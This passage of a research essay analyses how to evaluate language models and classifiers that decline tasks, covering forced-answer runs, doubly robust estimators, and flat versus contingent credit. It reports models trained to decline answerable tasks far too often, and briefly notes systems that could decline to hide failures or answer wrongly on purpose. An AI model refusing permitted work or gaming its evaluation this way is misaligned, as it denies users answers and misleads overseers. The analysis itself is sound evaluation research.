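Some of the difference probably comes from wording. The basic prompt that Wang and colleagues used gives the payoffs, followed by "Provide your best answer", which could easily be read as an instruction to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise asked for "an answer that maximizes the expected reward". But Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to decline if they weren't confident enough, and this changed very little, though a similar instruction had cut GPT-5-mini's coverage on PopQA to 29%.

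The most likely remaining cause is the type of question. PopQA and SimpleQA ask for single facts, and a model may be able to tell that it has no memory of an obscure person's birthplace. On a maths or science problem, the model reaches an answer with several lines of reasoning behind it, even if the reasoning is wrong. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied the type of question while keeping the prompt and models the same.

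How the payoffs are expressed may also matter. I-CALM gave points for declining, while Wang et al. and Mohamadi et al. gave zero for declining and penalised errors. The two forms can set the same confidence threshold for answering, but students respond to them differently, and models trained on human writing might too. An evaluator could test this by giving the same models the same questions under both forms, with payoffs for a correct answer, an error and declining of 1, −3 and 0 in one prompt and 1, 0 and 0.75 in the other.

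Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models had the information they needed to decline sensibly. A program compared each model's stated confidence with the threshold λ/(1+λ) to decide whether to answer, overriding the model's own choice. They report scores divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano from −0.69 to almost zero. These gains are weak evidence about the quality of the stated confidence, because declining every question would have scored zero and beaten all ten models. The models were badly overconfident on this set. Gemini-3-Flash, for instance, stated an average confidence of 0.89, about 0.5 higher than its accuracy.

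The results on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA questions, are better evidence. Averaged over all the penalties, the program raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.25 to 0.32 and GPT-5-nano's from 0.16 to 0.26. Both scores started above zero, so declining every question would have lowered them. The program must have used the confidence the models had stated, but not acted on, to pick out questions they were more likely to get wrong.

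## Finding out what the withheld answer would have been

To tell whether an agent declined tasks it should have answered, an evaluator needs to know how good its withheld answers were. An image classifier usually makes a prediction and then decides whether to show it, so an evaluator with access to the program can read the withheld answer. A language model that writes "I don't know" may never have settled on an answer. The evaluator then has to get one another way, and the choice of method can affect the result.

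### Removing the option to decline

The most direct method is a forced-answer run, which gives the agent the same task without the option to decline. The Maastricht examiners and Zong and colleagues asked for an answer after the student or model had declined. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked for one beforehand. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions made from SimpleQA, and it got 63.7% right. In a separate run with a fifth option for declining, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. If the questions it answered in the second run had the same results in the first, then 337 (637 − 300) of the 566 answers it withheld were right, or about 60%.

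Some of those answers were lucky guesses, and luck matters more when there are few options. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, reran true/false questions that three models had declined by choosing "Unknown". Without that option the models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the models could answer. But guessing alone gets 50%. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is

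(accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

where *g* is the chance of guessing right. For the true/false questions this gives 0.16/0.5, or 32%. For GPT-4o's withheld answers, with *g* = 0.25, it gives about 46%. That is probably too high, because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. One question asked who had received an engineering award and offered "Golden Gate" as an answer. If GPT-4o could always eliminate one option, *g* would be 1/3 and the share would fall to 39%.

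An evaluator should subtract the share of correct answers expected from chance when measuring what the agent knew, but not when checking its decisions against the answer threshold, because a lucky guess still earns a full point. With λ = 1, answering the declined true/false questions would have earned an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points each. With λ = 3, answering them would have lost an average of 0.36 points each, since 0.66 − 3 × 0.34 = −0.36.

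The forced answer may also differ from the one the agent would otherwise have given. Kumaran and colleagues checked whether a model's preferred option, excluding the option to decline, was the same in both runs. On questions the models answered, it stayed the same 78% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, 92% for DeepSeek and 90% for Qwen. On questions they declined, the figures were 67%, 67% and 77%. Part of DeepSeek's change may be noise, since its answers were sampled at random. Besides adding the option to decline, the second prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

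An evaluator who makes an agent answer a task it declined should change as little of the prompt as possible, because even removing an "Unknown" option can alter how the model responds. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel out in an average, so these forced answers are better evidence about a large set of declined tasks than about any one of them. They are poor evidence if the agent has a reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

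### Repeating the task

A single forced answer is either right or wrong, so estimating *p* takes several. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines a model's capability on a question as its expected accuracy over all the responses it might give. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) estimates this by sampling. In its example, three right answers out of ten give an expected accuracy of 0.3.

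Ten samples are too few for a task near the threshold. With λ = 3, the agent should decline a task with *p* = 0.7 and answer one with *p* = 0.8. In ten forced runs, an agent with *p* = 0.7 gets eight or more right 38% of the time, and an agent with *p* = 0.8 gets seven or fewer right 32% of the time.

The standard error of the share right in *n* independent runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To limit both kinds of mistake to 5%, the cutoff has to be 1.645 standard errors above 0.7 and 1.645 below 0.8. The two distances must add up to 0.1:

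1.645 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / √*n* = 0.1

This gives *n* ≈ 199, so telling the two apart on a single task takes about 200 forced runs. If the evaluator accepts a 10% chance of each mistake, about 120 are enough. Either number is hard to justify for one task, since the wrong decision loses only 0.2 points on average in both cases.

It is usually better to spread the runs over many declined tasks. One run on each gives their average accuracy but, as with the Maastricht students, the average doesn't show whether the agent knew some of the answers outright. In the 100-task example, the agent declines 30 tasks with *p* = 0.6 and 20 with *p* = 0.2, and on average 22 of the 50 forced answers are right. The result would also be 22 if the agent always got 22 of the tasks right and the other 28 wrong, in which case it should have answered the 22. A second run on each task distinguishes the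 two cases. Both runs would give the same result on every task if the agent were always right or always wrong on each, but with the original probabilities they differ on about 21 of the 50.

The estimate also depends on what varies between runs. Kumaran and colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question, shuffling the options each time. The share of correct answers measures how hard the question is across orderings, whereas the model's confidence in a single run applies to one ordering. A model could reasonably decline a question in an ordering that confuses it, even if it would answer correctly in most other orderings. If the prompt stays the same and the model always picks its most probable next word, every run gives the same answer, so repeating it adds no information. The sampling settings should match those the agent will have when deployed.

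Some training methods use a cruder test and count a question as known if any sampled answer is right. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes one such method among its baselines, with 256 samples per question. With that many samples, a question the model answers correctly only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of passing. Passing shows that the model can produce the right answer, but not that it does so often enough that it should answer.

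### Using other responses from training

Group-relative training already samples several responses to each prompt, so it provides an estimate of *p* without extra runs. Pan and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt and divide the number of right answers by the total number of answers, excluding declined responses. If three are right, one is wrong and four decline, the estimate is 3/4. All eight responses are to the same prompt, which avoids the main problem with forced answers.

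However, the estimate is based on only four answers here, and on fewer as the model learns to decline more. If the model declines a prompt 90% of the time, all eight of its responses are refusals in 43% of groups, which leaves the estimate undefined. Pan and colleagues make no adjustment in such groups.

Responses that answer may also come from better attempts than responses that decline. Suppose a model finds a promising method for a maths problem half the time, and its answers are then right 90% of the time. The other half of the time it gets stuck and declines, and a forced answer would be right 20% of the time. Estimating *p* from the answers in the training group gives 0.9, but for the withheld answers it is 0.2.

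*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains models that search for information. It treats a question as beyond the model's ability if none of the model's eight responses is correct. Late in training, it resamples such groups of responses up to twice, stopping if the model declines or answers correctly. This test always gives a result, but it can mistake declining for inability. If the model declines all eight times, the question counts as too hard even if the model would have answered correctly every time if it had tried.

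### Asking a model that was never taught to decline

A model trained to decline may keep declining after the evaluator removes the option. The evaluator can instead ask a version of the model from before that training. The experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* relied on this comparison.

Yang and colleagues take the questions the earlier model got right and measure the share that the trained model declines. They call this share the over-conservativeness score. If the earlier model gets 60 questions right and the trained model declines 12 of them, the score is 20%.

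The weakness is that the two models may know different things. Yang and colleagues note that training can correct a model's wrong answers but can also make it forget. The trained model might now get some of the 12 declined questions wrong, in which case it was right to decline them. An evaluator can partly check for forgetting using the questions both models answered. If the trained model also correctly answers 95% of the ones the earlier model got right, forgetting is probably rare. It may still be more common among the declined questions, since the models Kumaran and colleagues tested changed their preferred answers more often on questions they declined.

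### Estimating from records alone

Sometimes the evaluator can't rerun the agent. For instance, a hospital comparing two commercial programs for reading scans may see only the predictions each program gave. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats the withheld predictions as missing data, like unanswered questions in a survey.

They define the counterfactual score as the average score the agent would have had if it could not decline. When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this is its accuracy on all tasks, including those it declined. It equals

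(share answered × average score on answered tasks) + (share declined × average score of withheld answers)

The records show everything except the last quantity. In an example from Choe and colleagues, a classifier faces 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. It answers all the easy ones correctly. It declines 80% of the hard ones at random, and would get 80% of the hard ones right if it answered them all. The records therefore contain 50 right answers to easy tasks, and 8 right and 2 wrong answers to hard ones. Its selective accuracy is 58/60, or 96.7%, but its counterfactual score is (50 + 40)/100, or 90%.

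Choe and colleagues need two assumptions to recover the 90% from the records. The first is that scores are missing at random, which means that, among identical inputs, the ones the agent declines would have scored the same on average as the ones it answers. The agent may still decline hard inputs more often than easy ones. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds if the test data are independent of the training data, because the classifier can't see the correct label when it decides. The assumption can fail if the agent trained on the test set.

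Their proof also assumes that the classifier always makes the same prediction for a given input. A language model that reasons before it answers can give different answers to the same input. In the maths example above, getting stuck makes the model more likely both to decline and to be wrong, so its scores are not missing at random, even on a completely new test.

The second assumption, called positivity, is that the agent answers every input with at least some minimum probability above zero. The classifier in the example meets this assumption because it answers each hard task with probability 0.2.

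### The doubly robust estimator

Under these assumptions, the evaluator can estimate the counterfactual score from two fitted models. One predicts the agent's score *m* on a task from the tasks it answered. The other estimates the chance *q* that the agent answers the task. The estimate is the average, over all tasks, of

*m* + (*z*/*q*) × (*s* − *m*)

Here *z* is 1 if the agent answered and 0 if it declined, and *s* is its actual score, which the formula uses only when *z* is 1.

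The first term uses a predicted score for every task, answered or not. The second corrects those predictions wherever the evaluator can check them. The difference *s* − *m* is the prediction's error on an answered task, and dividing it by *q* gives more weight to the kinds of task the agent rarely answers. In the example, the agent answers one hard task in five, so the error on each hard task it answers is counted five times.

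Suppose the evaluator's first model predicts 0.967 for every task, easy or hard. The first term then averages 0.967, which is too high. On the 50 easy tasks the correction adds 50 × 0.033 = 1.67. The eight right answers to hard tasks add 8 × 0.033/0.2 = 1.33, and the two wrong ones subtract 2 × 0.967/0.2 = 9.67. The corrections total −6.67, or −0.067 per task, which brings the estimate back to 0.90.

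| Predicted score *m* (easy, hard) | Estimated chance of answering *q* (easy, hard) | First term | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8 (correct) | 1, 0.2 (correct) | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.967, 0.967 (wrong) | 1, 0.2 (correct) | 0.967 | −0.067 | 0.900 |
| 1, 0.8 (correct) | 0.6, 0.6 (wrong) | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.967, 0.967 (wrong) | 0.6, 0.6 (wrong) | 0.967 | 0 | 0.967 |

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be right. It doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few answers to hard tasks. If the agent had got seven of the ten right instead of eight, the estimate would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.85.

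Choe and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data, where they knew the true scores. Two classifiers sorted 2,000 random points into two classes, and each declined 80% of the points near its own decision boundary and 20% of the rest. Their counterfactual scores were 0.86 and 0.74, but their selective accuracies were closer, at 0.86 and 0.81, because the worse classifier had declined many of the points it would have misclassified. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference in counterfactual score. A valid interval should miss the true difference about 5% of the time.

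| Method | Misses with a random forest | Misses with an ensemble of several learners |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores only (plug-in) | 64% | 91% |
| Reweighted answers only | 14% | 3% |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 5% |

The reweighted intervals were also about twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. When simple linear models replaced these flexible learners, the doubly robust interval missed the true value every time. The classifier declines in a band around its boundary, which neither linear model could describe, so both models were wrong, as in the last row of the worked example.

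The researchers then compared image classifiers on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard set with 100 categories. They scored the predicted probabilities with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The first two comparisons paired classifiers that made identical predictions but declined under different rules, so the true difference in score was zero. Both 95% intervals, −0.005 to 0.018 and −0.014 to 0.008, included zero. In the third comparison, the classifiers made different predictions and the true difference was about −0.029. The interval, −0.051 to −0.028, correctly excluded zero but only just included the true value.

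The first of these results was partly luck. Both classifiers declined whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level, which violates the positivity assumption. Choe and colleagues explain that the estimate was still right because the two classifiers declined similar pictures and would have scored similarly on them (0.604 and 0.576).

### Tasks the agent always declines

If an agent always declines a certain kind of task, its records contain no evidence of how well it would have done on those tasks. Suppose the classifier in the example declined all 50 hard tasks. The records would show 50 right answers out of 50, and its counterfactual score could be anything from 50% (if every withheld answer was wrong) to 100% (if every one was right). More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. A statistical model could extrapolate from the easy tasks, but there would be no way to check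 the extrapolation against the records.

This is a serious limitation, because an agent that follows Chow's rule always declines tasks below its threshold. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, call the assumption of random declining impractical for systems that hand tasks to people. They use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it, to show whether the human or the model does better at the cutoff.

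The same idea can help with an agent that simply declines, if the evaluator can see its confidence. Suppose the agent answers only when its confidence is at least 0.75, and correctly completes 95% of the tasks just above that level. Unless accuracy drops suddenly at the cutoff, the withheld answers just below it would have been about as accurate, so the agent is too cautious. The evaluator can't conclude anything from this about tasks on which the agent's confidence was 0.2.

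Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require vendors to give evaluators a version of the system that reveals its hidden prediction in some minimum share of the cases it would decline. Without such a rule, a vendor could keep failures out of the records by having the system decline when it is about to fail. As an example, they cite a US investigation of 16 incidents in which, by their account, Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver just before a crash.

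The share can be small if there are many tasks. Suppose the agent from the original 100-task example faces 10,000 tasks in the same proportions and declines 5,000. A lottery picks 100 of those, or 2%, and the agent has to answer them. From these answers, the evaluator would estimate the accuracy of the withheld answers at about 44%, give or take 10 percentage points. With λ = 3, the 100 answers would lower the agent's total of 4,000 points by 124 on average. In a test, the evaluator could avoid this loss by leaving them out of the score.

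A lottery also simplifies the statistics, because the evaluator sets the chance of a compulsory answer and doesn't have to estimate it. In simulations by Choe and colleagues, where that chance had to be estimated, the intervals became unreliable once the minimum chance of answering fell below 0.2. If the agent commits to an answer before the draw, the scores are also missing at random, even for a model that sometimes gets stuck, because the draw doesn't depend on how its reasoning went. If the agent answers only after losing the draw, the compulsory answer comes from another forced-answer run and may differ from the one it would have given if it hadn't declined.

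## Deciding whether a right withheld answer should change the credit

An evaluator can learn from a forced-answer run that 22 of the cautious agent's 50 withheld answers would have been right. The evaluator then has to decide whether to take points off the agent's score of 40 for those 22 answers, ignore them, or award extra points for them.

The argument for taking points off is that the user needed 22 answers the agent could have supplied, and the user's loss is the same whatever the agent believed. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, called False Abstention Cost. Of the questions a model answers correctly under one prompt, it is the share that the model declines under another. If the first prompt made the agent in the example answer everything, it would get 69.5 tasks right on average. The cautious agent would decline 22 of those,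 so its False Abstention Cost would be about 32%.

The case for ignoring the 22 is that the agent was right to decline those tasks, given what it knew. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) call the underlying idea the control principle, which says that people are responsible only for events they can control. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* applies a similar standard to answers, though not to declining. In one condition where the model should decline, the study counts every answer as a failure, even one that matches the reference answer.

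An agent that withholds a right answer arguably deserves extra points because it still has the ability to answer and was careful in using it. Choe and colleagues imagine an image-recognition service with a free version that may decline and a paid version that always answers. A customer deciding whether to pay would want the free version's hidden predictions to be good, and might reward a service for them.

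### How contingent credit moves the threshold

Suppose declining earns *a* points if the withheld answer was right and *b* if it was wrong. The average scores are

answering: *p* − λ(1 − *p*)

declining: *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

Answering is better if *p*(1 − *a*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(λ + *b*), which means

*p* > (λ + *b*) / ((1 − *a*) + (λ + *b*))

The agent gains 1 − *a* by giving a right answer instead of withholding it, and loses λ + *b* by giving a wrong one instead of withholding it. The formula requires both amounts to be positive. If *a* is 1 or more, withholding a right answer scores at least as well as giving it. If λ + *b* is zero or less, giving a wrong answer scores at least as well as withholding it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, calls the equivalent requirements for a cost matrix "reasonableness" conditions.

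With λ = 3 and *b* = 0, different values of *a* have these effects:

| Credit *a* for a right withheld answer | Answer threshold | Error penalty that sets the same threshold when declining earns 0 | Tasks answered out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 50 to 80 (the 0.6 tasks are a tie) |
| 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 6 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 |

The third column is (λ + *b*)/(1 − *a*). Whenever the two conditions hold, some ordinary error penalty leads to the same decisions. Elkan makes the same point about any choice with two options and two outcomes, where the decision depends on only one number derived from the four entries in the table.

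Contingent credit can only move the agent's threshold for answering, which flat credit can also do. It can't make the agent answer the 18 middling tasks it would get right and decline the 12 it would get wrong, because the agent can't tell them apart. An evaluator who thinks the agent declines too often can lower λ and skip the forced-answer runs.

Some evidence for a lower answering threshold can look like evidence for penalising withheld right answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports training a language model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much more conservative and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 point worked better than a penalty of half a point. But the same penalty applied whenever the model declined an answerable question, whether or not it would have answered correctly.

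### Counting a lost success twice

Taking a point off for a withheld right answer can also be an accounting mistake. Elkan's example is a table of costs that came with a dataset of German loan applicants. In the table, lending to someone who defaults costs 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whatever the applicant would have done, so both kinds of refusal must cost the same. The 1 is the profit the bank missed, but that profit is left out of the table when the bank lends to someone who repays.

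As a result, the totals are wrong. If the bank has one customer of each of the four kinds, it gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If it has four customers who borrow and repay, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

The table still leads to the right decisions. The bank should lend when the chance of repayment is above 5/6, whether it counts the profit as a gain from lending or as a loss from refusing. The threshold changes only if the bank counts it as both.

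A penalty for withheld right answers counts the same loss twice. A right answer earns 1 and declining earns 0, so an agent that withholds a right answer already scores one point less than if it had given it. Setting *a* to −1 subtracts another point and lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 0.75 to 0.6. The cautious agent's score falls from 40 to 18, and the score of the agent that answers 80 tasks falls from 22 to 18. With any larger penalty the bolder agent scores higher, although a user for whom an error really is three times as bad as a right answer is good would be 18 points worse off with that agent.

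Extra credit distorts decisions the other way. If *a* is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.97. The agent should then decline even the tasks with *p* = 0.95, because declining earns 0.855 points on average and answering earns 0.8. If it declined all 100 tasks, the user would get no answers and the agent would average 62.6 points.

### Judging the decision by its outcome

A right withheld answer is weak evidence of needless declining, which a supporter of the penalty might say it is meant to catch. For example, the more timid agent described at the start also declines ten of the 0.95 tasks. On average, 31.5 of its 60 withheld answers would have been right, but only 9.5 of those come from the ten tasks it should have answered. The other 22, about 70%, come from tasks it was right to decline.

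People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, even when money is at stake. In the main experiment by Gurdal and colleagues, one student (the agent) chose between a lottery and a sure payment for another student (the principal). A die thrown in front of everyone then settled the lottery, even if the agent had chosen the sure payment. The principal could give up to $15 of the experimenters' money to the agent and a randomly chosen third person, in any split.

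Choosing the sure payment is like declining, and choosing the lottery is like answering. When the agent chose the sure payment, the die did not affect what the principal received. Principals still paid the agent about $1.67 less if the lottery would have won, after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choice and other factors. They gave most or all of the difference to the third person, so disappointment had not simply made them less generous. The result comes from 114 principals who each made ten decisions. The effect remained significant in further experiments where principals had to pay the agent out of their own money.

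The principals also rewarded good judgement, paying roughly 50 cents more for each dollar by which the chosen option's expected value exceeded the other's. In this experiment they could work out those values from the stated odds, but a grader usually can't see how likely the agent thought it was to be right. This leads to the more serious objection that a grader who can't observe beliefs has only outcomes to judge by.

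That is true of any single task, but it doesn't favour contingent credit. Flat credit also relies only on outcomes, those of the tasks the agent answers. The grader doesn't need to know what the agent believed, because flat credit gives the agent a reason to act on its belief. An agent that declines a task worth answering loses points on average, even if no one finds out what *p* was.

Knowing whether withheld answers were right is still useful for diagnosis. An evaluator can separately report the two shares that Zong and colleagues add together in their preferred measure. The cautious agent withholds 92% of its wrong answers and gives 68% of its right ones, while the agent that answers 80 tasks withholds 52% of its wrong answers and gives 94% of its right ones. Neither share has to count toward the score, and readers can weigh them by how harmful errors are in their own case.

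### Effort, noise and learning speed

A better argument for contingent credit is that a missed success can be evidence of how hard the agent tried. *Why Blame?*, a short research summary from the University of Melbourne, explains that a risky venture that pays off was probably more promising than it first looked, so someone who passed it up may not have looked closely enough. Similarly, a language model could decline a problem because it hasn't checked its working.

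Gurdal and colleagues analyse a model in which the agent can make a hidden effort to find out whether the lottery will win. The best contract for the principal pays the agent only if it chose the lottery and the lottery won, or if it chose the sure payment and the lottery would have lost. In the terms used here, the agent earns credit for right answers and for withholding wrong ones. The ratio of the two payments makes an agent that has learned nothing new indifferent between the options, so it can gain only by finding out more. For tasks with *p* = 0.6, this contract would put the threshold at 0.6 however harmful an error was, so a rule designed only to encourage effort can set the wrong threshold for the user.

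Flat credit also rewards effort. Suppose an agent faces a task with *p* = 0.6 and can check whether its answer is right. Under the basic rule with λ = 3, it should decline if it doesn't check, and score 0. If it checks, it can answer when it is right and decline when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6. Changing *a* to −1 and *b* to 3 keeps the threshold at 0.75 but raises the averages to 0.6 without checking and 1.8 with it, so the gain from checking doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. The evaluator could get the same effect by doubling the basic payoffs to 2 for a right answer, −6 for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

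In general, a rule that gives credit *a* for declining when the withheld answer is right and *b* when it is wrong can be replaced by a flat rule. The flat rule gives 1 − *a* for a right answer, −(λ + *b*) for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and the agent has the same reasons to check and to answer. An employer might still prefer the contingent contract, because wages cost money and it is hard to pay a negative wage, but neither concern applies to points. The two rules do differ if the agent can affect whether its withheld answer is right, since an agent that gets more credit for withholding wrong answers than right ones has an incentive to make its withheld answers wrong.

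Contingent credit also makes the score more random. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 3, each declined task scores −1 or 3 instead of always scoring 0. If the tasks are independent, the cautious agent's total has a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with about 12 under the equivalent doubled flat rule. The increase is modest, but contingent credit also requires 50 forced-answer runs.

In training, a forced answer provides information about whether answering would have been worthwhile. But if forced and ordinary answers are equally accurate, sampling another ordinary answer instead would provide at least as much. The exception is a model that already declines almost every time, because it gives few ordinary answers to learn from. Pan and colleagues report small gains over flat credit. At λ = 1, their method in effect sets *a* to −1 and *b* to 1, which keeps the threshold at 0.5.

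The usual form of group-relative training can also cancel the effect of the payoffs. *EchoSpec* (2026), a paper on training models that search for information, proves this for groups with no right answers. Suppose two of eight responses decline and six are wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation gives declining an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong answer −0.58, whatever the value of λ. If the two withheld answers were also wrong, *b* would cancel in the same way. In *EchoSpec*'s experiments, a penalty of only 0.1, which sets the threshold at 0.09, led models to decline answerable tasks 61% to 79% of the time within 50 training steps.

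The threshold formula describes what an agent should do under a rule, but training may produce different behavior. When penalties were small, the model in *Honesty Is a Race* still answered most of the problems on which its earlier success rate had been below the threshold, although under the formula it should have declined them. If a trained model declines too much or too little, the training method may be at fault, and contingent credit would not necessarily correct that.

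Flat credit is therefore the better default. An evaluator who wants a different threshold should change λ and report the withheld answers separately. Anyone who proposes contingent credit should show that it improves learning or effort more than a flat rule does with the same threshold and number of runs.

### Classification quality and rejection quality

The best-known measure that builds in contingent credit is classification quality, which the survey by Hendrickx and colleagues calls combined quality. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, proposed it for cases where nobody has agreed how much worse an error is than a rejection. It is

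(right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / all tasks

Researchers still use it for language models. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which is about models that read text in images, both call it Abstain Accuracy. It corresponds to setting λ and *a* to 0 and *b* to 1 in the formula for contingent credit, which gives the threshold of 0.5 mentioned earlier.

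A little algebra shows what the measure rewards. The number of wrong answers withheld equals all the agent's wrong answers, given or withheld, minus the wrong ones it gave. Classification quality, multiplied by the number of tasks, is therefore

right answers given − wrong answers given + all wrong answers, given or withheld

The first two terms are the ordinary score with λ = 1. The last term doesn't depend on which tasks the agent declines, so if two agents would give the same answers and differ only in when they decline, classification quality ranks them the same way as the ordinary score with an error penalty of 1. On the 100 tasks, the scores at λ = 1 are 39 for answering everything, 51 for answering 80 and 45 for answering 50. Adding the 30.5 wrong answers to each gives the 69.5, 81.5 and 75.5 reported earlier.

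Condessa and colleagues provide a correction for other penalties. They set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at ρ, which is 0.25 when λ is 3. A system that rejects a larger share of tasks, *r*₁ instead of *r*₀, is better if its quality *Q*₁ satisfies

*Q*₁ > *Q*₀ + (2ρ − 1)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

For the agents that answer 50 and 80 tasks, the right-hand side is 0.815 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.665. The cautious agent's 0.755 is higher, so that agent ranks first again. Condessa and colleagues also say that if the costs are known, a score based on them is the ideal measure.

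They propose a second measure, rejection quality, which compares the odds that a withheld answer is wrong with the odds that any of the agent's answers is wrong:

(wrong withheld / right withheld) / (all wrong / all right)

An agent that declines at random has a rejection quality of about 1. The cautious agent scores (28/22)/(30.5/69.5) = 2.9, and the agent that answers 80 tasks scores 9.1. The measure shows how well an agent picks out its errors, but not whether it picks out enough of them. An agent that declines one task it would have got wrong and answers the other 99 has an infinite rejection quality, however many of those answers are wrong.

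Classification quality has a different flaw when the agents being compared differ in ability, because the last term in the sum above favours the worse one. *Robust Hyperspectral Image Classification with Rejection Fields* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) describes a program that labelled the pixels of an image of north-west Indiana by crop and other ground cover. The program would have mislabelled all 20 pixels of oats but rejected every one, so its classification quality for oats was 100%. It would have correctly labelled all 237 pixels in one class of corn but rejected about 3% of them, so its classification quality for that class was only 96.6%.

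Choe and colleagues show how this can reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Classifier A, from their earlier example, would get 80% of the hard tasks right. Classifier B is the same except that it would get only 60% of them right.

| Classifier | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Score at λ = 1 | Classification quality | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
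| A | 58 | 2 | 8 | 56 | 66% | 90% |
| B | 56 | 4 | 16 | 52 | 72% | 80% |

B has the higher classification quality only because more of its withheld answers are wrong. The counterfactual score treats every withheld answer as if the classifier had given it, so it ranks A first. This score is the right measure if someone may later use the withheld answers, for instance when a driver fails to take back control of a car. However, it gives an agent no reason to choose between declining and answering, since both earn the same score. Flat credit gives the agent a reason to choose, and it also ranks A first at every error penalty, because A gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

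## Judging an evaluation that contains declined tasks

Evaluation reports usually give one or two figures for each model, and which model looks better can depend on which figures are chosen. Suppose models X and Y take the same 100 questions and state a confidence for each. X answers the 80 it is most confident about, and Y answers 50. Both models then answer the questions they declined in a forced-answer run.

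| Questions, in each model's own order of confidence | X right | X wrong | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first 50 | 49 | 1 | 47 | 3 |
| next 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| last 20 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 17 |

In the formulas below, *R* and *W* are the right and wrong answers a model gives, *r* and *w* are the right and wrong answers it withholds, and *N* is the number of questions. The values of *R*, *W*, *r* and *w* are 69, 11, 4 and 16 for X, and 47, 3, 23 and 27 for Y. Lower is better for the area under the curve and for over-conservativeness.

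| Measure | Formula | X | Y | Treatment of a right withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *R*/*N* | 69% | 47% | a failure, like a wrong answer |
| Coverage | (*R* + *W*)/*N* | 80% | 50% | a declined task like any other |
| Selective accuracy | *R*/(*R* + *W*) | 86% | 94% | ignored |
| Score at λ = 1 | *R* − *W* | 58 | 44 | 0 points |
| Score at λ = 3 | *R* − 3*W* | 36 | 38 | 0 points |
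| Score at λ = 9 | *R* − 9*W* | −30 | 20 | 0 points |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | average risk | 0.079 | 0.114 | a right answer |
| Precision of declining | *w*/(*r* + *w*) | 80% | 54% | counts against the model |
| Recall of declining | *w*/(*W* + *w*) | 59% | 90% | ignored |
| Over-conservativeness | *r*/(*R* + *r*) | 5% | 33% | counts against the model |

X has higher accuracy and Y has higher selective accuracy, but which is more useful depends on how bad an error is for the user. X scores 69 − 11λ and Y scores 47 − 3λ, so X is better when λ is below 2.75 and Y is better above that. X is the better choice for someone who wants ideas for a quiz and will look up every answer. Someone who will act on the answers without checking them, and for whom an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, is better off with Y.

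Readers can do this calculation with their own penalty if an evaluation reports how many tasks the model got right, got wrong, and declined. Coverage and selective accuracy together give the same information.

### Risk–coverage curves

The comparison changes again if the user can see each model's confidence and choose the level below which it declines. A risk–coverage curve shows the share of answers that are wrong (the risk) at each share of tasks answered (the coverage). To draw it, the evaluator sorts the tasks by the model's confidence, highest first, and calculates the risk for the first task, the first two, and so on up to all of them. At 50% coverage, X's risk is 2% and Y's is 6%. At 80% they are 13.75% and 16.25%, and at full coverage they are 27% and 30%.

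X has the lower risk at all three points. Y's selective accuracy is higher only because Y stops sooner. If X also stopped after 50 questions, it would score 40 points at λ = 9, twice as many as Y. So Y is the better choice for a careful user who can't change the cutoff, and X is better for a developer who can.

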